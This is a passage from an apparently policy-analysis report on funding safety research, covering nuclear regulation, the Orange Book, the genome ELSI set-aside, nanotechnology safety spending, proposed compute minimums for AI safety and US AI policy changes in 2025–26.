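The NRC's research budget quadrupled in its first six years and halved in the next five. The National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development* gives figures for three years. The table also converts the first two into 1985 dollars, using the price changes implied by the same document's figures for the electricity industry.

| Fiscal year | NRC research | In 1985 dollars | Idaho laboratory's share |
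|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $52 million | about $98 million | about 40% |
| 1981 (the peak) | $209 million | about $255 million | 39% |
| 1986 (planned) | $108 million | about $108 million | under 18% |

After inflation, the NRC's research in 1986 was almost 60% below its peak and only about 10% above its level in 1975.

In March 1979, between the first two dates, about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, though without a major release of dangerous radiation. Three years of figures aren't enough to attribute the whole rise in spending to the accident. LOFT already had funding in 1975, and spending on the Idaho laboratory that ran it grew as fast as the total.

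The Three Mile Island accident had a clearer effect on what researchers studied. The NRC had concentrated its research on the sudden break of a large pipe, but this accident began with smaller faults that operators misread. Afterwards the NRC moved money towards more complex accidents, the behaviour of melted cores and the strength of containment buildings. Industry representatives had complained for years that the AEC studied unlikely accidents, and they were partly right, although a meltdown turned out not to be unlikely.

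#### Why the money went away again

Much of the later fall happened because the NRC ended LOFT, by far its most expensive project, and spending should fall when a large experiment finishes. The Idaho laboratory's funding fell from roughly $82 million to at most $19 million, which accounts for about three-fifths of the total cut.

The rest of the budget still fell by about 30%, or more than 40% after inflation. The NRC cancelled all its research on advanced reactors and cut work on nuclear waste and the health effects of radiation. Its funding for universities dropped by two-thirds, to about $3 million. But it doubled its research on risk assessment, so it protected at least some of the work the accident had made urgent.

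Reactors ordered during the boom kept entering service through the 1980s, so the number that could have an accident was rising while the safety budget fell. Utilities had stopped ordering new reactors, which made research on future designs look less useful and could explain some of the budget's decline.

Industry didn't replace the lost government money. The Electric Power Research Institute, which American utilities set up in 1972, spent about 3% less on nuclear research in 1985 than in 1981, after inflation, and only about a third of the 1985 spending was for safety. But utilities did pay for a joint study of severe accidents when the NRC was considering new rules on them. As with DuPont's research on CFC substitutes, companies spent more when they expected regulation.

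Even after the cuts, safety had a large share of nuclear research. The NRC, the Department of Energy and the utilities' institute spent about $356 million on nuclear research in 1985–86. Counting the NRC's research and a third of the institute's as safety research gives about $130 million, or 37% of the total. At Anthropic, safety got 6% of research computing power in the one week for which the company has published a figure.

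The 37% leaves out reactor manufacturers, whose total research spending is unknown, and it is a share of a total that had shrunk because governments and utilities were developing fewer reactors. But it shows that a regulator with its own research budget can keep safety's share of research spending high even when the industry won't pay for safety research.

Here too, some of the spending labeled "safety" was not for research. The Department of Energy planned to spend about $50 million on the safety of light-water reactors in 1986. Most of it was for shutting down LOFT and for removing and studying the damaged core at Three Mile Island. Of this work, only the study of the core was useful research.

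#### Test facilities at risk

The decline continued for decades and spread beyond the United States. In November 1995, nine years after the Chernobyl disaster, an expert committee of the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), which represents mostly rich countries with nuclear industries, doubted that member countries could sustain enough safety research. According to the NEA's *Nuclear safety research in OECD countries* (1997), these countries agreed on what research they needed but were closing old test facilities and giving too little support to new ones.

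A second report in 2001, the NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research in OECD Countries: Major Facilities and Programmes at Risk*, identified facilities that the whole industry depended on and called on countries to fund them jointly. The NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research Support Facilities for Existing and Advanced Reactors* (2021) credits the earlier reviews with helping to keep critical facilities open, but also describes the recent loss of other facilities and of expertise. A later roadmap for reactor safety research, summarised by OurEnergyPolicy, warns that the gap between the facilities researchers need and those they have is still growing.

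Joint funding is a sensible answer to the spillover problem, since every country with similar reactors benefits from the same experiment. But it works only while enough governments care about the research.

The drop in reactor construction explains this later decline better than it explains the cuts of the 1960s. The NEA's annual report for 2018 described research spending and new construction as falling together in its member countries, which makes it hard to separate the two. Research may also have declined because decades of experiments had solved some of the problems. But existing reactors were getting older, which raises new questions about how their materials hold up, and designs for small modular reactors raise others.

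Even inexpensive research can also lose its funding once attention moves elsewhere. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group that had criticised the AEC's cooling rules in 1971, complained that the NRC was letting fire research stop for lack of funds. The group calculated that a year's work would have cost about as much as the NRC's annual conference, nearly $1 million.

Nuclear safety research tended to gain funding after a frightening event and lose it as the fear faded. The failed cooling tests led the AEC to ask for more research money, and the NRC's spending peaked two years after Three Mile Island, then fell by half within the next five years. A single measurement of labs' safety research taken soon after the 2026 AI break-ins is therefore a poor guide to how much they will do later.

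A test facility takes longer to restore than a research grant, which a country can restore in a year. The Atomic Energy Commission began planning the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) reactor in the early 1960s and was still building it when the controversy over emergency cooling broke out in 1971. AI safety research needs few facilities of this kind, so it should be easier to restart after a cut if the researchers haven't left.

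### Proving that a computer is secure

In the late 1960s, as large computers began to be shared by many users, the US military wanted to keep secret files on machines that people without security clearance also used. A Defense Department panel led by Willis Ware concluded that the military couldn't do this safely with existing technology, and expected the average commercial program to lack the necessary protection.

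*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes what happened next. Lipner took part in much of it, first as an adviser to the Air Force and later as a reviewer of the government's security standard. In 1972 another panel proposed a "reference monitor", software that would check every attempt to open a file. It had to protect itself from tampering and be small enough for experts to analyse completely. Roger Schell, an Air Force officer, proposed building it as a "security kernel" at the centre of the operating system.

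Researchers call such a system high-assurance. Its designers don't just test it and fix the faults they find, but give a rigorous argument, ideally a mathematical proof, that it always enforces its rules. The most influential rules came from a model by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula. In simplified form, a program may

read a file only if its own security level is at least as high as the file's

write to a file only if its own security level is no higher than the file's

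The second rule stops a general's program from writing to a public file. Without it, malicious code hidden in the program could copy secrets into that file for anyone to read.

#### The Air Force waits for industry

Schell arranged for the Air Force, the military research agency ARPA and the computer company Honeywell to share the cost of rebuilding the Multics operating system around a security kernel. Some senior Air Force executives objected that industry would solve any problem worth solving. Air Force headquarters never fully funded the project, and by 1976 the Air Force had cancelled it.

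Work on the new version of Multics ended early in the design stage, and neither industry nor anyone else completed it. ARPA, another government funder, kept the research going, and by the late 1970s it was helping to pay for at least four attempts to build secure operating systems. Government contractors did nearly all the work, and the companies that sold ordinary computers had little part in it.

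### Why buyers didn't want the most secure systems

The Defense Department then tried to create a market for secure computers. It would publish a standard, test commercial products against it and let companies compete to meet it. The standard, published in 1983, was the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. It sorted products into seven classes, the lowest of which meant only minimal protection.

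| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | The system also keeps track of what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | Files carry security labels, and the system enforces rules like Bell and LaPadula's | 28 |
| B2 | The system has a structured design and a formal security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A small security core controls all access | 5 |
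| A1 | Designers formally verify the design | 4 |

The officials behind the Orange Book expected companies to start at C2 and move up as demand grew. But only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above, and some of those were for new versions of the same product. In the mid-1980s IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, an operating system for personal computers, and gave it away to a security consultancy instead of continuing to sell it.

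Digital Equipment, then a major computer manufacturer, developed a security kernel for its VAX machines and sought an A1 security rating. It cancelled the evaluation in 1990 because it thought the market was too small. According to Lipner, nobody began a new system intended for B2 or above after that. These counts measure products rather than research spending, so they can't show exactly how much research stopped.

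#### Was the technology the problem?

The most secure systems were hard to use. The Naval Research Laboratory tried the Bell–LaPadula rules on a military message system and found the system almost unusable. An officer with secret material open may need to send an unclassified reply, which the rules forbid. Designers therefore exempted some trusted programs, but each exemption weakened the mathematical argument for the system's security.

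Proof had other limits. In *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), Donald MacKenzie and Garrel Pottinger describe how designers found it practically impossible to remove every covert channel, a way of passing information through something other than a file. For example, a program with access to secrets could keep the disk busy for one second to send a 1 and leave it idle to send a 0. Another program could read the message by measuring how fast the disk responds.

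These problems partly explain why commercial customers, who worried less about spies, didn't want mandatory controls, but they don't show that the research was finished. When people began looking for security flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, they found that evaluated products did no better than others.

#### Was certification too slow?

Companies complained about the evaluations. Government evaluators and companies argued over the meaning of the Orange Book in an online forum that grew to more than 2,500 entries. IBM expected a C2 rating for one product in 1984 but got only C1, because its engineers thought a required protection against leaking deleted files would slow the system too much. Evaluators later demanded extensive design documents even for C2 products, and companies hired people to write documents that their own programmers didn't use.

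But the burden of evaluation can't be the main reason for the lack of high-security products, because companies accepted it when they had customers. In 1987 the government adopted a policy, known by the slogan "C2 by '92", that agencies handling national-security information should use C2 systems. Companies completed 20 evaluations of all classes from 1984 to 1990 and 56 from 1991 to 1998, most of them at C2 and B1. They met the standard that the government required its agencies to buy and mostly ignored the higher standards it only recommended.

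#### Did the market move on?

The Orange Book also suited a kind of computer that was becoming less common. Schaefer notes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the Orange Book's classes were written explicitly for standalone machines. An article reposted on the Information Security News mailing list in 2001 blamed the Orange Book's end on networks, in which many small computers exchange data and a secure standalone machine offers much less protection. Several of the companies that had taken part disappeared as the computer market changed in the 1990s.

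This explains the Orange Book's final decline better than it explains Digital's decision in 1990. Lipner puts most weight on the size of the market. Government purchases were too small to change how companies built their products, and neither commercial nor government buyers valued what the Orange Book demanded. If the government had wanted A1 systems badly enough, it could have kept funding their development or required its agencies to buy them, but it had largely stopped the funding and never broadly required the purchases.

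Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, partly because it drew researchers into unproductive work such as formal models of mandatory security. He may be judging by the products of the time, since some of the underlying ideas proved useful later. Even so, his conclusion is a serious warning for AI, because a government can pay for a great deal of safety research, or require companies to do it, and still support the wrong research.

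### The revival of formal proof

Research on proving software secure recovered slowly. Formal methods, mathematical techniques for checking whether software does what its designers intended, remained obscure for decades, according to Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity*. They had a reputation for taking far too long and requiring a PhD to use.

In 2009 Australian researchers completed a proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, met its specification. The Orange Book's highest class had required proof only of the design, because its writers thought proof of the code was still out of reach. The kernel had to be small enough for the proof to be feasible, a requirement also set for the reference monitor in 1972.

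The US military again paid for much of the next step. Booz Allen's *The math that makes technology trustworthy* describes how DARPA, as ARPA was by then called, ran a programme on high-assurance military systems for four and a half years and used seL4 on unmanned vehicles. In one test, a team of hackers tried and failed to bring down a Boeing Little Bird helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who managed the programme, told Big Think that programmers need to verify only a thin base of code. They can then run ordinary software on top and prove that the rest of the system stays safe whatever that software does.

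This kind of security was cheaper than the kind the Orange Book described, because most of the software could stay as it was. DARPA has since tried to lower the cost further. The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* describes another DARPA programme, PROVERS, as an attempt to make formal methods usable by ordinary engineers.

Companies now pay for some of this work too. Airbus has used formal tools to check flight-control software for certain errors, and Amazon employs specialists to verify parts of its cloud services. Both have a strong commercial reason to do this, since a single fault could endanger an aircraft or affect a huge number of customers. This commercial demand came about two decades after Digital cancelled its kernel, and after governments had paid for much of the research that made the tools practical.

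AI may reduce the cost of proofs again. A language model can propose a proof, and a conventional program, if it works correctly, will catch any mistaken step. But a proof covers only the properties somebody has written down. Engineers can define what it means for a program to write to a forbidden file, though nobody yet knows how to define "causes no serious harm" precisely enough to prove it of an AI system. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update* introduced Fisher as the next head of ARIA, the British agency that has funded mathematical approaches to AI safety.

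## Do rules that reserve part of a research budget for safety work?

Since 1993, US law has required the government's genome institute to spend at least 5% of its genome research money on the ethical and social consequences of genetics. This kind of rule, a set-aside, guards against the loss of interest that shrank nuclear safety budgets, because the reserved amount moves with the rest of the budget. If a law reserves a fraction f of a budget B, and nobody spends more than the minimum, then

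S = f × B

and safety research has an elasticity of exactly one with respect to the whole budget. The share stays constant by design, but the rule has no bearing on whether the research is any good.

### The Human Genome Project

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy sponsored the American part of the Human Genome Project. In 1990 they began funding research on its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), such as whether an insurer could refuse someone because of a genetic test. The Energy Department reserved about 3% of its genome budget for this work, and NIH about 5%.

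Congress made NIH's share compulsory in the *National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act of 1993*. The clause, now in *42 U.S.C. § 285s. Purpose of Institute*, reserves "not less than 5 percent" of the money appropriated for the institute's genome work for ethics proposals. The only exemption lets the director spend less in any year after certifying to two congressional committees that too few of these proposals met the legal requirements for funding. This means the institute doesn't have to fund weak work to fill a quota, but a director reluctant to fund ethics work could also use the exemption to avoid doing so.

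ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) puts the set-aside at $23.53 million in fiscal year 2023. It describes this as 5% of the institute's extramural budget (the money for outside researchers), which would make that budget about $471 million. The statute doesn't mention the extramural budget. If outside researchers received 70% of an institute's money, 5% of their share would be only 3.5% of the whole, so the choice of base can matter as much as the percentage. Thirty years after the law passed, the programme still reported its funding as the 5% minimum, which suggests that the minimum has also acted as a maximum.

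The money did produce research. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute, by its sixth year the programme had funded studies and education projects, held workshops and policy forums, and set up a joint working group to advise both sponsors. The institute judged that the programme had met and exceeded its goals, but it was assessing its own programme. Hoke reported in *Genome Project Ethics Office Is Achieving New Prominence In National Policy Debates* that the programme's influence on decision-makers was rising, but that was in the early years, when the first results were only just coming in.

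Critics complained that this scholarship changed very little. A committee of the House of Representatives argued in 1992 that the programme had no way of turning its findings into policy. Congress did not ban genetic discrimination by health insurers and employers until 2008, and patients' groups and scientists had also lobbied for the ban, so it is hard to say how much the research contributed. Its effect on the science is even harder to find. The reserved money went largely to scholars outside the sequencing laboratories, which had little obligation to act on their work.

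ELSI research was closer to AI governance research than to technical safety research, so the comparison is loose. Still, an AI set-aside could fail in the same way if it funded research that model developers were free to ignore.

### Nanotechnology without a fixed share

The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which the US government set up in 2000, coordinates federal research on materials between about 1 and 100 nanometres in size. Particles this small can enter cells, and in some animal studies carbon nanotubes scarred the lungs. The initiative therefore had a budget category for environmental, health and safety research, but no rule set how much money it should get. The National Academies' *Review of the Federal Strategy for Nanotechnology* explains that the initiative had no money of its own and no authority over the agencies' budgets. Each agency decided how much safety research to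 fund.

| Fiscal year | Safety research ($ million) | All nanotechnology research ($ million) | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 37.7 | about 1,300 | 2.9% |
| 2008 (estimate) | 58.6 | 1,491 | 3.9% |
| 2010 | 90 | about 1,900 | 4.7% |
| 2024 | 53.9 | 2,248 | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | 49.1 | 2,122 | 2.3% |
| 2026 (request) | 15.5 | 1,449 | 1.1% |

The last three rows come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). They cover the category "responsible development", which isn't identical to the older one, so comparisons with the earlier rows are rough.

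Safety spending grew 2.4-fold between 2006 and 2010 while total research spending grew about 1.5-fold, an elasticity of roughly 2.3. So safety's share can rise quickly without a set-aside, though in this case it rose under pressure. The White House's budget and science offices had told agencies since 2004 to give safety research high priority, and researchers, companies and consumer groups were all asking for more of it.

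Andrew Maynard, chief science adviser of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a Washington think-tank programme, was among those who wanted a fixed share for safety research. In 2008, while Congress was considering a bill to renew the National Nanotechnology Initiative, he asked it to reserve at least 10% of the initiative's budget for this work. In 2010 that would have meant $190 million instead of $90 million. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2013), the House passed the bill by 407 votes to 6, but the Senate never acted on its own version. Congress never adopted the 10% minimum.

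#### When the money stopped growing

Total nanotechnology funding rose by 18% between 2010 and 2024, less than inflation. Spending on safety fell by 40%, so its share roughly halved. The change of category may explain part of this decline, and toxicologists may have answered some of the early questions.

But nanotechnology was also moving out of the laboratory, and more people come into contact with it outside. Applications and devices rose from under 24% of the initiative's spending in 2016 to over 38% in 2024. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised its own nanotechnology spending from just under $8 million a year to more than $11 million as companies submitted more products for review. The FDA classed only $1.7 million of its 2024 spending as responsible development, but in this case at least, commercial growth created work for a regulator and the regulator's research budget grew.

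The 2026 budget request is the clearest example of what a set-aside would change. The administration proposed cutting nanotechnology research by 32%, responsible development by 68%, and funding for the institute that studies workers' safety from $8 million to nothing. Congress decides the final amounts. A 5% set-aside wouldn't have prevented a cut, but it would have kept at least $72 million for safety instead of the proposed $15.5 million.

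### How agencies counted safety research

Even the share reported in the good years was probably too high. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, read the description of each 2006 project. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) found that 22 of the 119 projects that agencies had reported as safety research had another main purpose. These 22 accounted for about $7 million of the $37.7 million. Many of them used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazardous chemicals, and officials said they had put them under safety because no other category fitted better.

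GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) repeated the exercise for 2010 and found that 43 of 236 projects, worth $15.5 million out of $91.4 million, may not have been primarily about safety. Twenty of them came from the National Science Foundation, which had counted any project with some relevance to safety, although the official definition required safety to be the primary aim. The FDA reported all its regulatory research on nanotechnology as safety research, although its job includes checking whether drugs work.

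Outside reviewers were more critical. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Federal Nanotech Risk Research Plan Still Comes Up Short* put highly relevant risk research at about 1% of federal nanotechnology spending in 2005. It considered only 40% of the projects listed in a later federal safety strategy highly relevant. The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed the strategy and also objected that the government had counted work on basic nanoscience and applications as risk research.

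The National Nanotechnology Coordination Office's *Statement in Response to NRC Report* (2009) responded to the council's criticism by calling its recommendations substantial and important. But GAO had asked in 2008 for clearer guidance on what to count, and the agencies still didn't have it in 2012. GAO now lists that recommendation as closed but not implemented.

Projects doubtfully classed as safety work made up about 19% of reported safety spending in 2006 and 17% in 2010. They inflated the total in both years, but because their share hardly changed, most of the rise between those years was probably real. However, no agency had a quota to meet, and a legal minimum would have given them all a reason to stretch the definition of safety work further.

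### One third of AI research budgets

The best-known proposal to reserve AI research money for safety appeared in *Science* in 2024, when Bengio and many co-authors called on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They pointed out that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety, and that the open problems, such as overseeing systems more capable than their supervisors, needed research breakthroughs that companies couldn't count on getting in time.

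Reserving a third of a research budget for safety means spending one dollar on safety for every two on everything else, a safety tax of 50%. Anthropic's split is 6 units of research computing power for safety and 94 for capability. If capability work stayed the same, safety would have to grow to 47 units, or 7.8-fold. At the 26% annual growth estimated earlier for technical safety staff, the field would need about nine years to grow that much. Automated researchers might shorten this considerably, but a company forced to spend the money next year would have trouble finding good uses for it. An exemption like the one in the genome law would help, provided that someone other than the company decided when it applied.

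The figure of one third doesn't come from a calculation of how much safety research AI needs. This objection isn't decisive, because nobody can do that calculation yet, and Bengio and his co-authors could reasonably reply that a few percent is very unlikely to be right. A more practical worry is that the target covers "safety and ethical use". The broader the purpose, the less new safety research a company needs to reach the target. In *Whose Safety?*, adding ethics papers nearly doubled safety's 2025 share.

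### Minimum shares of computing power

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed reserving computing power instead of money. It made the proposal after more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of controlling the pace of AI development. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a lab that must use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, which leaves at most 5% for capability research.

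The customer minimum limits how fast the frontier moves while letting the company earn money from its chips. The safety minimum ensures that some of the chips taken from capability research go to safety. Under this split, safety would get 83% of all research computing power, compared with 9% in Gan's reference scenario. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough that companies could effectively use all of it for capability without doing much harm. It would rise to 25% only if the arrangement seemed to work.

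The AI Futures Project calls its proposals tentative and says it spent less than a week on them. It also acknowledges that even honest safety research would speed up capability somewhat. In its projections, it assumes that the 25% for safety advances capability as much as another 5% of direct capability research would, which doubles the effective amount. Under Gan's square-root assumption, capability would then advance about 41% faster than with the 5% alone.

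A constant percentage also slows development at the wrong time. Most of the extra months come while models are still fairly weak, but the AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable later, when models are more dangerous and more useful for safety research. Foreign competition also limits the policy. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, so a purely American rule couldn't last long unless China adopted a similar one. On the other hand, a numerical minimum applies equally to every company, so it is harder for a government to use against a company it dislikes than a rule based on judgments of risk would be.

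Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, prefer a danger threshold to a standing share for safety work. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues suggest defining in advance when automated AI research becomes severely dangerous. The government would give a company incentives only after it crossed that threshold, to shift resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or to wider use of existing AI. This approach imposes little burden if the danger never arrives. But people may not agree that a threshold has been crossed until long afterward, a problem the AI Futures Project raises about waiting in general. Safety research that takes years would also need to start before then.

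### Metering and relabelling

Computing power is easier to check than a research budget. Gan cites work showing that inspectors could use chip monitoring to verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. OpenAI's 20% pledge had no such check.

Metering still requires decisions about what to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the computing power that goes into a system, including everything upstream of the final version. That is sensible for measuring how large a model is, but it would create a loophole in a safety minimum. Suppose a lab uses 90 units of computing power to train a base model and 10 to make a version of it refuse dangerous requests. If the lab could count everything upstream as safety work, it would report 100 units instead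 of 10. A safety minimum has to count each unit once, under the purpose the lab used it for.

The customer minimum also has loopholes. A lab could sell computing power to an outside firm, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The lab could also train its next model on records of customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project proposes banning both practices and giving auditors the access of privileged employees so they can check that the customers are real.

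Purpose is much harder to observe than quantity, because the same chips can run both kinds of experiment. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool". Suppose a lab has a research budget of 100 units, 5 of which go to safety, and a new law requires 10%. The lab can meet it in two ways:

| | Real safety research | Capability work reported as safety | Other capability work | Reported safety share | Real safety share |
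|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 5 | 0 | 95 | 5% | 5% |
| New research | 10 | 0 | 90 | 10% | 10% |
| Relabelling | 5 | 5 | 90 | 10% | 5% |

In the last row, the lab has moved 5% of its budget from one heading to another. The reported safety share has doubled, though every researcher is doing the same work as before. The lab might not have to lie to do this, because training on users' preferences, ordinary computer security and work on making agents more reliable all have some relevance to safety. The National Science Foundation accepted some relevance as sufficient.

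More generally, if a fraction r of the reported safety research is really something else, a minimum of f delivers only

real safety share = f × (1 − r)

If 17% of reported safety work were misclassified, the error rate GAO found for 2010, a 10% rule would put 8.3% of the budget into safety work, and a government could correct for this by raising the minimum to 12%. If only 40% of the reported work were relevant, as the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies judged for projects in the federal strategy, the same rule would deliver 4%. Raising the minimum would then work poorly, because a lab that can relabel 5 units of other research as safety work can probably relabel 15.

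Auditors could read the code and interview researchers, but many projects serve both safety and capability, and the company will know far more than the auditor about which one mattered.

The AI Futures Project therefore wants auditors to check whether a lab has published the work, which is easier. By default, the lab would have to publish all the results and code produced with its safety computing power. Auditors could approve exceptions, for example for code that reveals a model's design, but would make sure that any advance in capability was published. A lab that secretly hoped to use this computing power to improve its models would pay for all the research and share the benefit with its competitors.

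Requiring publication reduces the temptation to use reserved computing power for capability research, but may not remove it. Suppose a unit of that computing power is worth 8 to a company if used for secret capability research, 2 if used for published capability research, and 1 if used for safety research. The publication requirement rules out the first use, but the company will still prefer published capability research to safety research, and its rivals will get the results as well. The rule works only when safety research is worth more to the company than published capability research, or when auditors can at least recognise the worst cases.

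A publication requirement could also make the safety research less useful. A lab that must publish its experiments may keep its newest models and methods out of them, so its researchers would be studying systems unlike the ones that worry people. The AI Futures Project suggests letting the work stay private instead. Auditors would estimate how much the company would gain from any capability advances in the work, and the minimum would be adjusted to match. But auditors would then have to judge the purpose of the research, which the publication requirement was supposed to avoid. The group recommends trying a safety minimum of 5–20% first, partly to work out how much secrecy the research needs.

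## Did AI safety research slow when US federal support weakened in 2025?

President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI on January 20, 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). A new order, published eleven days later in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review every policy and action based on the old one. AI companies kept increasing their spending, so this period should be a good test of the by-product position.

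The 2025 cuts are a weak test of whether AI safety research needs policy support, because the government's main AI-testing body kept its budget and most of the science grants that officials cancelled had little to do with AI safety. Safety's share of papers at the main conferences kept rising through 2026, but many of the safety researchers were probably still using grants awarded before the cuts.

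### A new name and the same budget

The US AI Safety Institute opened in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. Early in 2025, NIST rewrote its agreement with the institute's outside scientific partners. It removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias", according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST also dropped work on tracing where content comes from and labelling synthetic content.

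In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that its main job looked much the same, because CAISI would still test models, make voluntary agreements with companies and develop security guidance.

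Britain had made a similar change four months earlier, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and disinformation from its work (Fortune, 2025). But that institute has far more money than CAISI, so a new name is poor evidence of a funding cut.

CAISI received $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $11.0 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million federal loan that CAISI can spend over two years.

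A budget that stays flat while capability investment grows has an elasticity of zero. If Josh You's estimate of Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 is right, the company spends $10 million, the equivalent of CAISI's annual budget, on computing in a little over two hours.

Congress also set a minimum for NIST's AI funding but a maximum for CAISI's share of it. According to Federal Budget IQ, the 2026 agreement provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, from safety groups to the software company Workday, asked the House to increase both amounts.

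### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI lost independence rather than money. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor resigned within months, and CAISI has had only an acting director since, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. In November, two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the staff's findings. Others think that being closer to the president might give CAISI more influence and money.

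In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. CAISI had earlier published a comparison of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. Two people familiar with its work told the publication Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research. So the research may not have slowed much, but other researchers can no longer learn from or criticise new results. This is the clearest fall in output since 2025, and it happened without a budget cut.

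The tests also seem to have little effect on decisions. CAISI was only marginally involved when the administration restricted two Anthropic models and delayed one of OpenAI's, and no company has to follow its advice. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for those models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have found some that were not made public.

A public testing body could do useful work on methods for testing AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told AP that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act, even when they only book a flight. If testers check only that the agent booked the right flight, they will miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

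### Cuts to science and cuts to safety

The National Science Foundation (NSF) cancelled around 430 grants within days in April 2025. They were worth about $328 million and included work on deepfake detection, disinformation and election security, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). By late May the NSF had cancelled more than 1,700 grants. The American Educational Research Association's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations as Layoffs and Closure of Division of Equity* (2025) reports that 800 of these were for science education and nearly 300 for the social and behavioural sciences, together about 65% of the total. By November the number was nearly 2,000, though 420 of those grants had resumed, according to The Guardian (2025).

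Officials targeted research on diversity, environmental justice and misinformation, as Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* (2025) explains. Some of that research overlaps with AI safety in a broad sense. ETO's definition includes bias, and deepfake detection protects people from a harmful use of AI. Very little of the targeted research concerns models that pursue unintended goals, so a count of safety papers based on a narrow definition might not change even if all the cancelled projects had ended for good.

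Disputes with particular universities did affect computer science grants. The government suspended NSF grants worth about $90 million at the University of California, Los Angeles, according to Grant Witness' *NSF Grant Suspensions at UCLA total $90M lost in value*. They included six grants from the Robust Intelligence programme, worth $2.7 million, and six from Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, worth $2.2 million. These twelve grants made up about 5% of the suspended funding, and AI safety's share must be smaller, because both programmes fund many other subjects.

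In April 2026 the NSF suspended 18 grants at Berkeley over claims that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. According to Grant Witness (2026), the researchers say they had no foreign funding. Grant Witness suspects that the real target was the university system, whose staff had successfully challenged earlier grant terminations in court. Berkeley researchers contributed to 412 of the safety articles in ETO's count for 2019 to 2024, so a dispute unrelated to AI could interrupt safety research there.

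The administration's budget proposals treated AI better than most sciences. According to WBHM's *Scientists reel as turmoil roils National Science Foundation*, the 2026 request would cut climate research, clean energy and much social science but keep AI research at its current level. A scientist studying why language models fail could present the work as AI research and hope to keep the funding, and so was in a better position than one studying whom biased models harm.

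Congress largely preserved core science funding for 2026, as ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports. NIST even appeared to get a large increase, but Gates and Szakal's figures show where the money went:

| NIST funding ($ million) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
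| Outside projects chosen by Congress | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Total, including other programmes | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

The 2026 total rose by 60%, but without the outside projects it rose by only 2.3%, and the laboratories' funding fell slightly.

The 2027 request would cut the laboratories by another 14% while raising CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. Some of the extra money would go to testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats. But NIST also wants CAISI to speed up AI innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI, so not all of the $17 million increase would go to safety research.

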